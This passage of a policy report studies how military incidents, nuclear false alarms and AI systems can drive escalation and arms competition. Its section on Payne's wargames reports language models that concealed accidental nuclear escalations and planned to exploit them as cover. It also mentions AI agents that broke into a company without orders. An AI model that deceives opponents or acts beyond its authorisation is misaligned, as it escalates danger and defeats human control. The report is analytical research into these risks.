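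The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He argues, in Burr's summary, that a false alert could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or with higher political tension. Such a coincidence was possible. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the United States had detected real Soviet launches in March 1980, and that the area one missile might have been heading for included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

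Moscow learned of the November alarm from American newspapers, if not earlier. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that top American leaders had not known about it. Officials had apparently played down the alarm to keep the public calm, but this frightened the Soviet government.

The American reply took almost three weeks and called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". One State Department adviser thought the wording gratuitously insulting, but the Pentagon and Brzezinski had taken charge of the draft. The wording was harsh partly because NATO was about to decide on new nuclear missiles in Europe, and officials feared that Moscow would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet government answered that its concern had been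 "profound and natural". Carter's government had an innocent explanation for the incident and good evidence to support it, but its reply turned the exchange into a quarrel.

### 1983: the airliner, the satellite alarm and Able Archer

The events of 1983 began in the spring, when American naval aircraft deliberately provoked the Soviet Union with a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, north of Japan. Pentagon staff conceded that aircraft had probably flown over the islands, but the State Department rejected the Soviet protest because the United States did not recognise the islands as Soviet. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded with a "shoot to kill" order against any further intruders, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

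On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed off course, and killed all 269 people on board. The American government condemned it as the killing of civilians. Privately, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told an East German colleague that Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a reconnaissance mission, and that they would not have fired on a passenger flight. In public, Andropov called the flight a provocation by American intelligence. In late November the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, decided not to shoot down another aircraft that strayed in the same way.

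Andropov's order probably made the next intrusion more dangerous, although nobody can show that the airliner would have survived without it. The deaths then led the Soviet leadership to restrict the use of force. Repeated incidents can therefore loosen or tighten a state's rules for using force, depending on whether the latest one looked like an insult or a disaster.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely signalled an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an attack, since frightened officers would have questioned him. Americans did not know about the alarm at the time, so it could not affect what they believed about the Soviet Union.

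Historians disagree most about Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Many accounts date it to 2 to 11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes this, citing an American air force report. Miles gives 7 to 11 November.

The main evidence for a near miss is a 1990 report by a presidential advisory board, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). The board had access to American intelligence files and interviewed more than 75 officials. It found that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter and grounded all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November 1983. It concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American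 air force general, saw signs of the Soviet alert but chose not to raise the readiness of his own forces. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

Miles thinks the board mistook American fears about Soviet thinking for evidence of Soviet thinking. He traces much of the story to one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky. A spy inside NATO had told East Germany that the alliance was not preparing for war. Soviet officers also listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo discussed domestic business at its next meeting, although it had held an emergency session after the airliner incident.

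Miles also relies on the timing of the alert. He argues that Warsaw Pact forces ended it on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when a frightened government would have kept it in place. According to the advisory board, flights stayed grounded a day longer. If the board is right, at least some precautions lasted into the nuclear phase, and Miles's argument is somewhat weaker.

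Each camp can use the testimony of Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer. He said that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise, not preparing a strike. In the fuller version that the National Security Archive published, he added that they could not completely rule one out.

The evidence against a deliberate Soviet first strike is strong. The archive, which defends the idea of a war scare, finds no sign that a launch was imminent. However, Perroots worried about what might have happened if he had answered the Soviet alert with one of his own, and the Soviet records do not settle that question. CIA staff who reviewed his complaint in 1989 agreed that another officer might have responded with an alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". Researchers may find it harder to cite those documents because the State Department has removed them from its official history (National Security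 Archive, 2025). Many Soviet records also remain closed.

President Reagan came to think that Soviet leaders might be afraid. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. The following June, he read a CIA summary of Soviet war preparations and called it "really scary". He concluded that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to talk to them in person, according to the National Security Archive (2013). His national security adviser later remembered him as more dismissive, but the diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. Believing that a near miss happened can apparently encourage restraint, even if historians later doubt that it did.

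### India and Pakistan, 2001 to 2025

Each of the crises below began when militants attacked people in India or Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and usually accused the Pakistani state of supporting them, which Pakistan denied. A government that suspects a rival of secretly acting through a private AI company would face a similar problem.

| Crisis | Trigger | India's military response | Depth and means | How it ended |
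|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Attack on parliament in New Delhi, then on soldiers and their families at Kaluchak | Mobilised about 500,000 troops for some ten months | Massed on India's side of the border | American diplomacy and a Pakistani promise to stop militants crossing |
| 2008 | Ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai | No strike | None | American pressure, and arrests in Pakistan |
| 2016 | 19 soldiers killed at a base in Uri | Special forces raids | A few kilometres into Pakistani-administered Kashmir, on foot | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
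| 2019 | 40 paramilitary police killed at Pulwama | Air strike near Balakot | Beyond Kashmir into Pakistan proper, with guided bombs | Pakistan struck back, then released a captured pilot |
| 2025 | 26 civilians killed near Pahalgam | Four days of strikes on alleged militant sites and later air bases | 100 km or more, with missiles, guided bombs and drones | Ceasefire on 10 May |

In 2008 a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice then reached the real minister, who said he had made no such call. AI systems that imitate voices would now make such a hoax easier.

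The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan was more dangerous than its quick ending suggests. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, while Indian air defences mistakenly destroyed an Indian helicopter. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that India believed Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons, and that Pakistan's army chief denied this and suspected India of the same. Pompeo had an interest in presenting himself as the man who prevented a war, so his account needs support from Indian or Pakistani records.

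### Whether each round raised the floor

Many analysts argue that India must now respond to each crisis at least as forcefully as it did to the last. The table partly supports them. India's response grew stronger in each of the three crises after 2008. If the four responses from 2008 onward had come in random order, the chance of a steady rise would have been only 1 in 24. But that calculation starts from the mildest response of all, the one to the 2008 Mumbai attacks. India had mobilised half a million troops in 2001–02, so its restraint after Mumbai was a step down.

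The table also leaves out attacks that did not become crises. In January 2016 militants attacked the Indian air base at Pathankot, and India let Pakistani investigators visit. Two months after the raids of September 2016, militants killed seven soldiers at Nagrota, and India announced no similar operation. In May 2025 India said it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. That November a car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort killed at least a dozen people. India called it terrorism but did not strike Pakistan in the following weeks. India is clearly prepared to go further than it was in 2008, but it can still choose to do much less.

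Worse attacks do not explain the increase, since the Mumbai attack had more than six times as many victims as the Pahalgam attack. The government that took office in India in 2014 promised a tougher policy. India also bought more accurate long-range weapons, which gave it options it had lacked in 2008. Each operation that ended without a general war may have persuaded planners that the next step up was safe. This would be an example of the tendency Dillon and Tinsley found to treat near misses as successes, and it could contribute to the increase even if neither government had become more hostile.

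### Drones in May 2025

India began its strikes on 7 May with missiles and guided bombs. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later acknowledged losses without giving a number. For the next two days both sides relied heavily on drones. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 of them against 36 places in one night, and Pakistan claimed to have brought down 77 Indian drones by 9 May. Neither figure has been independently confirmed. Some of the drones were Israeli-made Harops, which circle until they find a target such as a radar and then dive into it. Others seem to have been cheap decoys meant to expose air defences or use up their ammunition.

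Drones let India and Pakistan keep attacking each other without risking more pilots. Neither public demanded revenge for lost drones, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's wargames. But the drones also spread the fighting to cities far from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and India cited Pakistani drone and missile attacks as a reason for hitting air bases on 10 May. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Drones may have delayed the strikes on the air bases or helped cause them, and four days of fighting is too little evidence to tell which.

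No public account attributes any of these strikes to a malfunctioning AI system. The May 2025 crisis is therefore evidence about the use of uncrewed weapons between nuclear rivals, and only indirectly about AI incidents.

### Conditions for restraint

Five conditions recur in the crises that calmed down: secure nuclear forces, time to check information, direct contact, outside mediation and shared fear. None has been properly tested, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a general war for comparison.

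**Secure retaliatory forces.** A government that could still retaliate after a surprise attack has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. American commanders could wait in 1979 because they had missile submarines at sea. Soviet leaders felt less secure in 1983 because Andropov believed that new American missiles in Germany could reach their targets in about six minutes. The Soviet Union later developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were dead. Secure forces can also make smaller fights more likely, since each side expects the other to stop before nuclear war, and India's growing strikes fit that pattern. Most AI incidents would not affect nuclear forces, but if an AI agent got into nuclear command networks, even a harmless intrusion could make a government doubt that its weapons would work.

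During the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers had only minutes to decide, but they could compare the faulty display with satellites and radars that showed nothing unusual. The victim of a stray AI agent usually has days or weeks, but it lacks a second source of evidence because the developer holds the best records. AI could also weaken the checks that worked in 1979. If two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, one fault could cause false alarms in both as often as once in 1,000 days.

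Direct contact can help rivals calm a crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged explanations of the stray U-2 within a day. After its 2016 raids, India phoned Pakistan's military to say it planned no more. The quarrel over Brezhnev's letter shows that contact can also do harm if the reply is slow or rude. In an AI incident, the official who answers the phone may not know what the AI agent did, and will need the company's help before saying anything useful.

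American officials helped end most of the India–Pakistan crises. In May 2025 Pakistan thanked the United States for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two countries' military officers had settled it directly. A government may also take more risks, such as striking harder, if it expects Washington to step in. The United States and the Soviet Union had no stronger state to restrain them, although the UN secretary-general proposed a pause during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China would also have no stronger state to restrain them after an AI incident.

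A near miss can make rivals want safeguards if it frightens both of them, as the Cuban missile crisis did. After the May 2025 crisis, India and Pakistan both claimed victory, and within months Pakistan announced a new army rocket force. The CNAS essay on accidental war recommends settlements that let both rivals claim success. Such settlements help end a crisis, but they can also leave each side confident about the next one. Most AI intrusions so far have done too little damage to scare two governments at once. The closest case came in April 2026, when Mythos alarmed both Washington and Beijing, and officials began discussing an emergency channel because of what an AI system might do.

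## What happens when incidents follow each other within hours

Several dangerous incidents happened within hours of each other on 27 October 1962, but people could still decide how to respond to each one. If both sides used automated systems, people could lose that chance. When each system responds to the other by preset rules, one malfunction could set off several exchanges before anyone has assessed the first event. Each government might then mistake the effects of a single fault for a series of attacks.

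### One fault, four events

Suppose two rivals, Northland and Southland, both patrol a strait. A crewed Northland ship controls a group of drones, and a faulty software update gives one drone the wrong position.

| Time | What happens | Why | How the other side sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A Northland drone enters Southland's airspace | Faulty navigation update | An incursion |
| 5 seconds | A Southland coastal station jams the drone | Standing rule for intruders | Interference with a drone over international waters |
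| 20 seconds | A second Northland drone fires at the station | Standing rule to protect other drones | An unprovoked strike on Southland's soil |
| 90 seconds | A Southland battery fires a missile at the ship | Standing rule to hit the source of an attack | An attack on a crewed ship |
| 15 minutes | Both defence ministers receive their first reports | | |

Southland's minister hears about an incursion and a strike, while Northland's minister hears about jamming and a missile. Neither gave an order that day. The navigation fault also caused Northland's records to show the drone outside Southland's airspace, so Northland's officials believe Southland started the exchange.

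The strike should worry Southland's minister less than it seems to. Suppose the incursion rightly raised her estimate that Northland is hostile from 20 to 33 per cent. If she treats the strike as separate evidence of the same strength, her estimate rises to 50 per cent. But the second drone would have fired under its standing rule whatever Northland's intentions were, so her estimate should stay at 33 per cent. She would need to know the rule to see this, and Northland almost certainly keeps it secret. The rule does suggest that Northland is careless, because it lets a drone fire at a foreign coast without human approval.

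The exchange depends on three automatic responses in a row. If any of them had needed a person's approval, the exchange would at least have paused. Some weapons already respond automatically. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes the Phalanx, a weapon on US Navy ships that can engage incoming missiles by itself because the ship could be lost while waiting for a sailor's approval. However, shooting down a missile is much less provocative than firing back at whoever launched it. There is no public record of two armed forces' automated systems having an exchange like the one in the table.

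Leys compares the danger to "flash crashes" on Wall Street, which some people blame on trading programs that respond to each other's sales by selling more. In the crash of May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. The recovery began after a futures exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no higher authority could impose a similar pause on two rival armed forces.

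Testing can't remove the danger either, because neither side can test its systems against the other's real ones. Leys adds that an adaptable enemy could easily beat a perfectly predictable weapon, so armed forces have a reason to accept some unpredictability. They also keep replacing their systems, so what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next. A recorder could show afterwards why a weapon fired, but by then the two sides might already be fighting.

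### From human players to language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which people played the governments in an East Asian crisis where AI and autonomous systems were widespread. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also worried that machines would be worse than people at recognising when an opponent was trying to de-escalate. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

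In wargames published in 2024, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, took the place of people. Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries and found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, with some signs of arms races. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to models and to national security experts. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. These early tests used models that are now several generations old, and Payne thought the tests were too simple to show how reputations develop during a long crisis.

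Payne, of King's College London, designed a longer game and tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each player assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved, and the action did not have to match the announcement.

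The study became known for the figure of 95 per cent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary critical of such research, reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure is the share of games, not of decisions, in which at least one side took an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike (20 of 21). Claude took such an action in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

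The share of individual decisions was much smaller. Payne counts 28 such actions that were followed by another turn, out of about 650 choices. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be only about one choice in ten. The category also includes two higher steps that are threats against cities, not strikes, so 95 per cent may overstate how many games involved the use of a weapon.

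The models were still far more willing to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level move, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

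### Accidents the opponent could not recognise

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The program told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the more extreme action. The models could use their public statements to explain what had happened.

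Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. No model told its opponent that an action had been unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. Some saw an advantage in staying silent. Claude reasoned in one game that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless. Kennedy did explain the stray U-2 to Khrushchev, but only the next day, after Khrushchev had complained about it.

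Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude made unreliable announcements and tended to escalate, but did not consider that this escalation might have been accidental. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

Some of this suspicion was reasonable, though. The models made at least 268 nuclear-level moves and had 46 accidents, so a player who assumed that every such move was deliberate would have been right more than four times in five. Accidents in the game also only made already threatening moves worse, whereas the owner of a drone that strays across a border in peacetime may not have intended any threat. The game is therefore better evidence about accidents in the middle of a nuclear crisis than about the first incident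 in a series.

Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. In both accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In one game it ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both games ended on that turn, before GPT-5.2 could explain or its opponent could hold back. A government that has already escalated close to all-out nuclear war has very little margin for a malfunction.

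### How much depends on the rules

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side took the more extreme action, and a side won outright if it gained enough. Threats against cities had their full effect only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted to make such threats had a reason to use one first. Unlike human leaders, the models also had no voters, families or populated cities to lose.

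The prompts also encouraged the models to use force. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, they were told that the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model that attacked in that scenario was partly following its briefing.

Even so, the rules don't explain everything, because the choice of model clearly mattered too. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. The deadline games also had different scenarios,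 so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

These deadlines limited the number of turns. The models could reason for as long as they needed, and they produced about 780,000 words over the tournament. Payne's study is therefore evidence about how models behave when they are running out of turns and how they interpret accidents, but it did not test what happens when systems respond to each other in seconds. Payne acknowledges that the study's percentages are imprecise because it included only 21 games.

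A more basic objection is that governments do not plan to give models this role. No nuclear-armed state has said it would let a model decide whether to launch. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers argues that these promises were easy to make because political leaders would never want to give up such an important decision. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's armed forces, none of which concerned using AI for nuclear decisions.

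Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He expects the models to have more influence on earlier steps, such as choosing targets and judging whether an opponent is escalating. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow a model's advice against their own judgement. But by the time a leader asks for advice, officers may already have used AI to decide which reports to pass on and what to call them. In the Northland example, the crisis could begin without any minister consulting a model.

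AI Frontiers also describes machine speed as a real danger, but for a different reason. Governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of incoming missiles and decide on a response. Hypersonic gliders can manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders may detect them later and have less than ten minutes. Soviet leaders feared such short warnings in 1983, but gliders could make them more common. Leaders in a hurry may settle on the first explanation or plan they hear.

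### Whether a person would catch the mistake

A rule that a person must approve each attack helps only if that person has time to check the target and is willing to overrule the machine. During the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers, an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so each target may have received much more than four minutes of attention, but the pace gives some idea of the pressure on the people checking.

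Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

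*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger test with a military task, involving 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, chosen at random. They were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and the advice was sometimes wrong. Participants could then change their answer.

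Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI can become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

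These rates do not measure mistakes directly, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one and rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel do such identification work, but trained operators who have seen their system fail might be more careful. The results do suggest that teaching people about AI could make their checks more useful.

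When participants were told that both advisers had been extensively tested, they changed their answers more often on the human analyst's advice than on the AI's. They favoured the AI only when both were still in training, perhaps because they expected an inexperienced person to make more mistakes than an unfinished program.

Military users can also trust machines too little. Horowitz cites an almost ten-year-old survey in which soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when both had identical capabilities. The military scholar Paul Lushenko has since surveyed American officers about AI and found that they did not automatically trust it. Distrust would help if a machine wrongly reported an attack, but it would do harm if the officer on duty ignored a machine's correct assessment that a drone's odd path looked like a navigation fault.

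Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to change over time. People may at first trust it more than it deserves. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do. He considers the early period the most dangerous for relations between nuclear powers. But different units, or two rivals, could be at different stages, so one side might act on an alert that the other would have questioned.

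### Which states have most reason to automate

Horowitz argues that a state's incentive to take these risks depends mainly on how confident it is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. If it trusts its submarines to survive, it can wait while people check a warning, so it gains little from a faster but less reliable system. But a state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first few minutes may see automatic retaliation as its only way to deter an attack. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

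Russia is a harder case because it has a large arsenal and missile submarines, yet has shown interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and in uncrewed bombers. Horowitz explains this by Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely more on nuclear weapons early in a war. This is plausible, but confidence is hard to measure from outside. If analysts infer a state's lack of confidence from its interest in automation, they can't use that lack of confidence to explain the interest. Horowitz acknowledges that there is still too little evidence for strong claims about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

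The type of government may also matter. Autocrats often distrust their soldiers, who might refuse an order or turn their weapons on the regime. Horowitz thinks this could make autocrats more willing to replace people with machines, including in nuclear forces. AI Frontiers concludes almost the opposite, that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to give consequential decisions to anyone or anything else. The two views are compatible if an autocrat uses machines to replace the soldiers who carry out orders but still decides which orders to give. This would still remove people who might question a mistaken launch.

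Conventional weapons can also undermine a state's confidence in its nuclear forces. If AI speeds up conventional war so much that a government fears losing before it has time to consider its response, it may plan to launch its nuclear weapons on the first warning or let local commanders decide whether to launch them. AI might also help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts this would be easy, because a missile launcher can move before a strike arrives, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors. But governments can still act on the fear that an enemy could do it.

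A series of incidents could therefore make dangerous automation more attractive even if none of them did much damage. If repeated intrusions made a state's leaders doubt their nuclear command network, by Horowitz's reasoning they would have a stronger incentive to build a system that could retaliate without it, even if they believed every intrusion was an accident.

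## How incidents change military AI programmes

Nuclear command is a small part of what armed forces do with AI. An incident can also change how much they spend on drones, cyber tools and decision support, how soon they put new systems into service, and how thoroughly they test them. Some of these changes speed a programme up, while others slow it down.

### From an incident to a programme

An incident can prove that a capability exists. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but any military cyber unit that read the reports learned that hundreds of agents could attack a real company without orders. Wars can have the same effect. Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to speed up military competition because these wars test AI in combat and spread what works. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon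 creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People still steer most of those drones remotely, so the figure is better evidence for the effect of cheap drones than for that of AI.

Officials who see that a technology works may fear that a rival will get it first. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French progress. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

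Incidents can also push armed forces to delegate more to machines. If a rival's AI agents can exploit a weakness within minutes, a defender whose staff need an hour to approve each countermeasure will want software that acts without waiting for approval. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expects cyber warfare to adopt AI fastest, because the logistics of physical war don't slow it down. He added that American officers often talk of keeping humans "in the loop", but said this is not official US policy.

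Governments may spend money to prevent a repeat of the failure, as NATO members did after the drone incursions. This spending can alarm a rival, even though it seems the least threatening kind. A tool that finds weaknesses in a ministry's own software will also find them in a rival's if both use the same products. Guns that automatically shoot down stray drones add another automatic response at a tense border.

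A military can instead respond to an incident by pausing and testing more. In 1963 the American submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a strict programme for checking the parts that keep a submarine watertight. Scharre cites SUBSAFE as a reason for the submarine force's extremely low accident rate. The navy kept building submarines throughout the Cold War, so an accident can make a programme safer without ending the competition behind it.

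Scharre thinks most of the military tolerates accidents more readily. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders who regard such losses as part of the job may not see a malfunctioning drone as a reason to stop.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who also pioneered numerical weather forecasting, proposed a simple model of arms races in the 1930s. It describes how quickly a state changes its level of armaments:

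dx/dt = ky − ax + g

- *x* is the state's own level of armaments, and *y* is its rival's.
- *dx/dt* is the rate at which *x* changes, here in units per year.
- *k* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's armaments.
- *a* is how strongly the cost and burden of its own armaments hold it back.
- *g* is grievance, meaning pressure to arm that does not depend on either side's armaments, such as an old territorial dispute.

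If the two states are identical, *y* equals *x*, and their armaments stop changing at *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*). With *a* = 0.3, *k* = 0.2 and *g* = 1, that level is 10 units. At that level, each state adds 2 units a year in response to its rival and 1 because of its grievance, but cuts 3 because of the cost.

Suppose an incident frightens both states into adding 2 units at once but changes nothing else. Their armaments drift back towards 10, and half the increase is gone after about seven years. Now suppose a series of incidents adds nothing at first but permanently raises *k* to 0.25. Armaments then settle at 20 instead of 10.

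| Years later | After a one-off increase of 2 | After a lasting rise in *k* to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| Eventually | 10 | 20 |

Lasting changes in how strongly states react therefore matter more than any single incident. They are also harder to notice, because a one-off increase raises armaments more for the first three years. An analyst who checked budgets soon after an incident could easily worry about the one-off increase instead of the lasting change.

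Once *k* reaches *a*, there is no stable level. If both are 0.3, each state adds one unit a year indefinitely, and if *k* is higher than *a*, the yearly additions keep growing. Just below this limit, small increases in *k* raise the stable level sharply. With *a* at 0.3, raising *k* from 0.25 to 0.29 moves it from 20 to 100.

Incidents could change the other terms too. If resentment permanently raised *g* to 1.5 in the original example, armaments would settle at 15. If incidents instead led both states to demand expensive testing, raising *a* to 0.4, the level would fall to 5. The same series of incidents could therefore speed up or slow down a competition, depending on what governments learned from it.

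The model is too simple to predict budgets. Richardson compared it with the combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and found a very close fit, but he had only four data points. Nobody has measured *k*, *a* or *g* for military AI. A government also reacts to what it thinks its rival has, and software is much harder to count than battleships.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

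Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

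In Scharre's view, the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and policy, but military AI does not meet the one on spending. One estimate put American military research spending on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 budget year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a broader category that covers drones as well as software, but this was still less than 2 per cent of the total.

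However, Wallace's test is a poor way to detect an AI race, because AI makes up such a small share of military spending. If AI takes up 1 per cent of a defence budget, doubling it in one year raises total spending by only 1 per cent. AI spending would have to grow elevenfold to raise the total by 10 per cent on its own. According to an estimate that Mishra and colleagues cite, world military spending on AI doubled between 2022 and 2023, which would count as very fast growth if Wallace's thresholds applied to AI alone. But growth from a low base is common when armed forces adopt a new technology, whether or not they have a rival.

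China announced increases in total defence spending of 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. In January 2026 President Trump called for an American military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027 instead of $1 trillion. That increase would be well above the threshold, but most of the money would go to things other than AI, and Trump proposed it months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

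Scharre prefers to call military AI competition a security dilemma. The harm, he notes, comes when a state responds to a rival that has made it less secure, and it can be serious even if neither side spends much. Making a rival less secure is not harmful in itself, since it may deter an attack. If both states automate to gain speed, neither gains a lasting advantage, and both end up with forces their leaders find harder to control. He compares this to biological arms races in which predators and prey evolve to outrun each other. By 2025 he was calling the relationship between the United States and China an "adoption competition", because he thinks success depends more on finding good uses for AI than on having the best technology.

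Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips. But they think China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the United States is already racing. Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an arms race because it might encourage other states to take shortcuts. Rendall and colleagues' doubts do not settle whether there is a race in military AI, since a state uninterested in superintelligence could still be buying military drones as fast as it can.

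### Whether competition lowers safety standards

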